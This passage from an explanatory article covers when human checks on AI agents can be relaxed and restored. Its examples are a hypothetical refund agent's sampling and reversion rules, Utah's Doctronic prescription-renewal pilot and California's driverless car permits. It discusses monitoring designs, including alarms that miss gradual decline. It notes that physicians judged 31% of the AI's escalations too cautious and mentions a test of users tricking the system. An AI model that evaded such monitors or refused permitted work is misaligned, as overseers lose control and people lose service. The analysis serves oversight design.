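The payment caps, the monitor, the daily ledger check and the sample of 20 refunds a day continue for as long as the agent works. A critical error still sends refunds back to approval at once. The retailer also goes back to approval if a 30-day sample of 600 refunds contains three material errors. If 0.1% of refunds have material errors, this happens by chance in about 2% of periods, or once in three or four years. If the rate rises to 0.5%, it happens in 58% of periods, and at 1% it happens in 94%.

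An alarm that responds only to sudden changes would be a poor substitute. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that reduces an agent's authority when its readiness score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, and restores it only after three good observations in a row. They compared this with a rule that needs three observations to either reduce or restore authority.

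When the score dropped suddenly, the agent had too much authority for 0.8 of the 20 steps in the bad period under the fast rule and 9.8 under the slower rule. When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule almost never reacted, and the agent had too much authority for 16 to 19 steps, against about 10 under the slower rule. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score, but did not test it. The data were synthetic and no real agent took part, although the weakness follows directly from the rule. A refund agent whose error rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each month could go a year without triggering such an alarm. The same rise would eventually exceed the retailer's limit of three errors in 600.

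Reversion should also apply to one action class at a time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks. If an agent fails too often in one category of incident within a set period, it loses some of its authority for that category only.

Tests can catch some problems before they reach customers. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for checking coding agents, would replay old test cases and automatically demote an agent if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse. AWS mixes artificial cases, for which the correct behaviour is known, into a small share of live work, and compares the tools the agent used, and their order, with that behaviour. Kang and Wang repeat their tests if seven days have passed since the last evaluation.

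AWS also reinstalls the last stable version when an agent's safety score falls too low. Doing the same could let the retailer avoid a new trial. If a model update causes errors and the retailer returns to the exact configuration that passed, the old record applies again, as long as the controls and the kinds of refund haven't changed.

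## Two real trials: prescription renewals in Utah and driverless cars

The invented retailer sets its own rules, but a public authority decides when a company may remove a human check in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals and under California's permits for driverless cars. In both cases, a mistake can injure someone.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system also checks a database of past prescriptions. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

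State and federal law technically don't allow software to renew prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own rules for the pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of a three-phase trial. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

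| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

The retailer skips the second of these phases and goes straight from approval to a sample. Utah can justify the extra work because a wrong renewal can do more harm than a wrong refund.

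### 250 of what?

Published accounts disagree about how the first phase is measured. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients, whatever drugs they take.

The state later changed the rule to something close to what the January report described. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the signed text either.

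The change makes phase 1 much longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, including heart medicines, antidepressants and eye drops. If those are the groups the office means, physicians must review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase 1. Under the old rule, prior review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets. Each group now has its own record, as Jarmak recommends for action classes.

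Counting 250 prescriptions can provide less independent evidence than counting 250 patients, because one patient's renewals all depend on the same medical history. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal.

### A count without a pass mark

In phase 1, Doctronic has to measure how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The agreement sets no minimum for any of these. Taken literally, it ends phase 1 after 250 patients even if the physicians disagreed with the AI about half of them.

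In practice the state has kept more control than that. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. But no numerical threshold has been published, so outsiders can't tell which results would lead the office to refuse the next phase.

Even a perfect phase 1 would prove little about rare mistakes. By the zero-error formula, 250 independent cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. If the AI wrongly renewed one prescription in 100, it would still have an 8% chance of making no errors in 250 cases. Another 1,000 cases without an error would lower the limit to about 0.24%.

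Later Utah agreements do have pass marks. Physicians must agree with Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system that only just passed the first stage could still have a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. If it only just passed the second, the rate could be up to about 1.6%, judged on that stage alone.

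Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams, including to new patients. In the first phase, two physicians check every prescription. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), each move to a new phase requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the cases the AI must hand to a physician. Like the retailer's two error limits, these conditions allow some ordinary disagreement but no failure of the most serious kind.

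### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The percentages below come from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the last column shows what they would come to for 1,000 requests.

| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| Physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
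| Physician wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician considered this appropriate | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician considered it too cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains another agreement figure, 97%. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. For 97% of the AI's recommendations, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The second physician agreed with the AI in about 43 of the 65 disputed cases per 1,000 requests, leaving about 22 still disputed.

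The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only disputed recommendations got a second opinion, which could only raise the total. Suppose second physicians had also read the 655 undisputed cases and questioned 5% of them. Both physicians would have agreed with the AI on about 622 of its 720 recommendations, or 86%. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of how often one reviewer agreed with the AI.

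Neither figure measures errors. A physician's request for a recent blood test, for example, doesn't show that the renewal would have harmed anyone. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's own analysis rated the disputed cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The page also mentions an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users try to trick the system.

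Agreement can also hide errors, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a hospital stopped a drug last month and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap. A full health record may contain test results, new diagnoses and allergies that a dispensing record lacks. This information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. The retailer has the same problem when two checks rely on the same faulty warehouse record.

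The precision of the 91% agreement rate also depends on the number of recommendations reviewed. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives only percentages. If the physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%. If they reviewed 500, the range would be about 88% to 93%.

Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the pass marks in the newer pilots, 98% for Legion and 95% for Nolla, and even the 97% would meet only Nolla's. The comparison is rough, since the pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently, and it may be unfair to Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but gave no figures. If two careful physicians agree on only 91% of cases, an AI can't reach 98% unless reviewers stop objecting. In its *Regulatory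 Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish their disagreement rate beside a measured rate for disagreement between people. They should also publish the date of each move between phases and the results that justified it.

### The medical board's request for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately until the two sides had discussed it. The members objected that nobody had consulted the board before the system went live. They also argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check for new drug interactions, as News From The States reported. Doctronic replied that physicians were overseeing every prescription in the first phase, according to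 Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*.

The state refused the next day. It relied on the same point, that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision, and added that the office received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot. Officials also noted that the board's role is advisory, and they invited the board to examine the results. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

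The state had a good argument against suspending phase 1, because a physician could still stop a bad renewal and a suspension would have stopped evidence from being collected. But its reply gave no evidence of how many bad renewals the physicians catch. The physicians work for Doctronic, and nobody has reported testing them with deliberately planted errors. The argument also no longer applies once phase 2 begins, and the board's clinical objection is strongest for the later phases.

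The office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. In October 2026 it announced a network of outside evaluators and three new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Outside evaluators approved by the office will also vet new proposals before a pilot starts.

### Changes during the trial

The office tightened the pilot while it was running. It removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines, from the pilot. In its May memorandum it also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal of three blood-thinning drugs, and that patients taking them see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. The office considered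 making this compulsory but concluded that doing so would add only modest safety and that patients without a regular doctor would lose access.

The memorandum also covered Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company could not be liable for malpractice. The office wanted that clause deleted. It also wanted renewals exempted from a cap on damages of 200 dollars or six months' fees, whichever was greater.

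After physicians judged 31% of escalations too cautious, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office said it was in no hurry for that change. A retuned system would be a new configuration, but the agreement provides for regular updates without restarting the count. TechTarget reports a similar concern from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that once people accept an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

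### Where the pilot stands and how it can end

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after launch. Its article describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

The agreement's 12 months began when it was signed in October 2025, but the first renewals came only in December or January (accounts differ). A pilot can therefore run out of time before it has enough cases. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months, and must do so at least 30 days before the agreement ends. The office's general guidance allows up to two extensions, neither of them automatic. As with the retailer's trial, the legal relief lapses unless someone decides to continue.

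Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a repair plan, and the agreement is void if the plan is inadequate. The agreement has no smaller step, such as an automatic return from phase 2 to phase 1 after a harmful renewal. The office could impose one, since Doctronic has to follow any further safeguards the office prescribes. The office has put such a step in writing for the newer pilots in which an AI diagnoses and treats patients. In those pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

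### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Unlike Utah's physicians, a safety driver cannot approve each action in advance, so even the strictest stage for cars relies on the driver to watch and take over when something goes wrong.

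Companies that test cars have to report collisions within ten days. They also file yearly counts of miles driven and of disengagements, the times when the software gave up control or the driver took it. Disengagements can fall because the driver pays less attention or because the company chooses easier streets.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars at each testing stage. Like Utah's 250 patients, this is a count that can reveal only common problems. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out a crash rate above about one per 17,000 miles, but 50,000 miles is far too few to learn anything useful about fatal crashes.

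Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took years to move through the stages. It received California's first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018. In August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

The evidence gathered since then far exceeds what any permit required. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is the company's own comparison, but the difference is big enough that modest errors in the human baseline wouldn't reverse it. Deaths are much harder to judge, because the calculation Bishop and colleagues cite requires 275 million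 miles without a fatality, slightly more than Waymo had driven.

### The freeway withdrawal

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

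An average over 270 million miles could not have shown whether the cars handle freeway closures, because closures make up a tiny part of those miles. California acted on what were effectively near misses and withdrew permission only for the condition in which they happened. The retailer could do the same by having the clerk handle voucher refunds again and leaving the rest to the agent. Waymo's national pause covered more than California's order, which makes sense if cars in other states could make the same mistake.

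California has also moved a company back a whole stage. After a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise could therefore return to stricter oversight, just as an AI agent can return to human approval if its approval queue still works.

### How the two compare

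| | Prescription renewals in Utah | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI policy office, with the agency that licenses professionals | The DMV and, for paid rides, the Public Utilities Commission |
| What they count | Patients or prescriptions, and agreement with physicians | Miles, collisions and disengagements |
| What remains without prior review or a safety driver | Physician review afterwards, pharmacists, and patients who ask for a physician | Remote support staff, collision reports and the police |
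| How reversal works | The office can restore review or end the agreement | The state can suspend a permit or exclude one kind of road |

In both trials, the company supplies most of the data, but someone outside the company can stop the trial. An ordinary business that loosens oversight of its own software agent has no outsider with that power. The retailer's finance director can refuse to finalise the change, but works for the company that would save money from it.

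Driverless cars are also much easier to compare with humans, because insurers and police have recorded human crashes for decades and a serious collision is hard to miss. Nobody keeps similar figures for wrong refunds, many of which go unreported. Prescription errors are closer to wrong refunds than to crashes, since a patient may take an unsuitable drug for months before anyone connects it with a symptom.

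Waymo can also pool evidence from hundreds of millions of miles, because many cars do the same task with similar software. A business's agent may take only a few thousand actions a month, spread over several action classes, and its supplier may replace the underlying model twice a year. The business will rarely collect a long enough record to detect rare harm before the configuration changes.

Returning to human oversight is easier for most software agents than in these two trials. Waymo had no drivers waiting to take over its freeway rides, so passengers lost the service. Utah can restore prior review, but a patient may already have a 90-day supply of the wrong drug at home. The retailer can put a clerk back in charge of refunds within an hour if it has kept one available.
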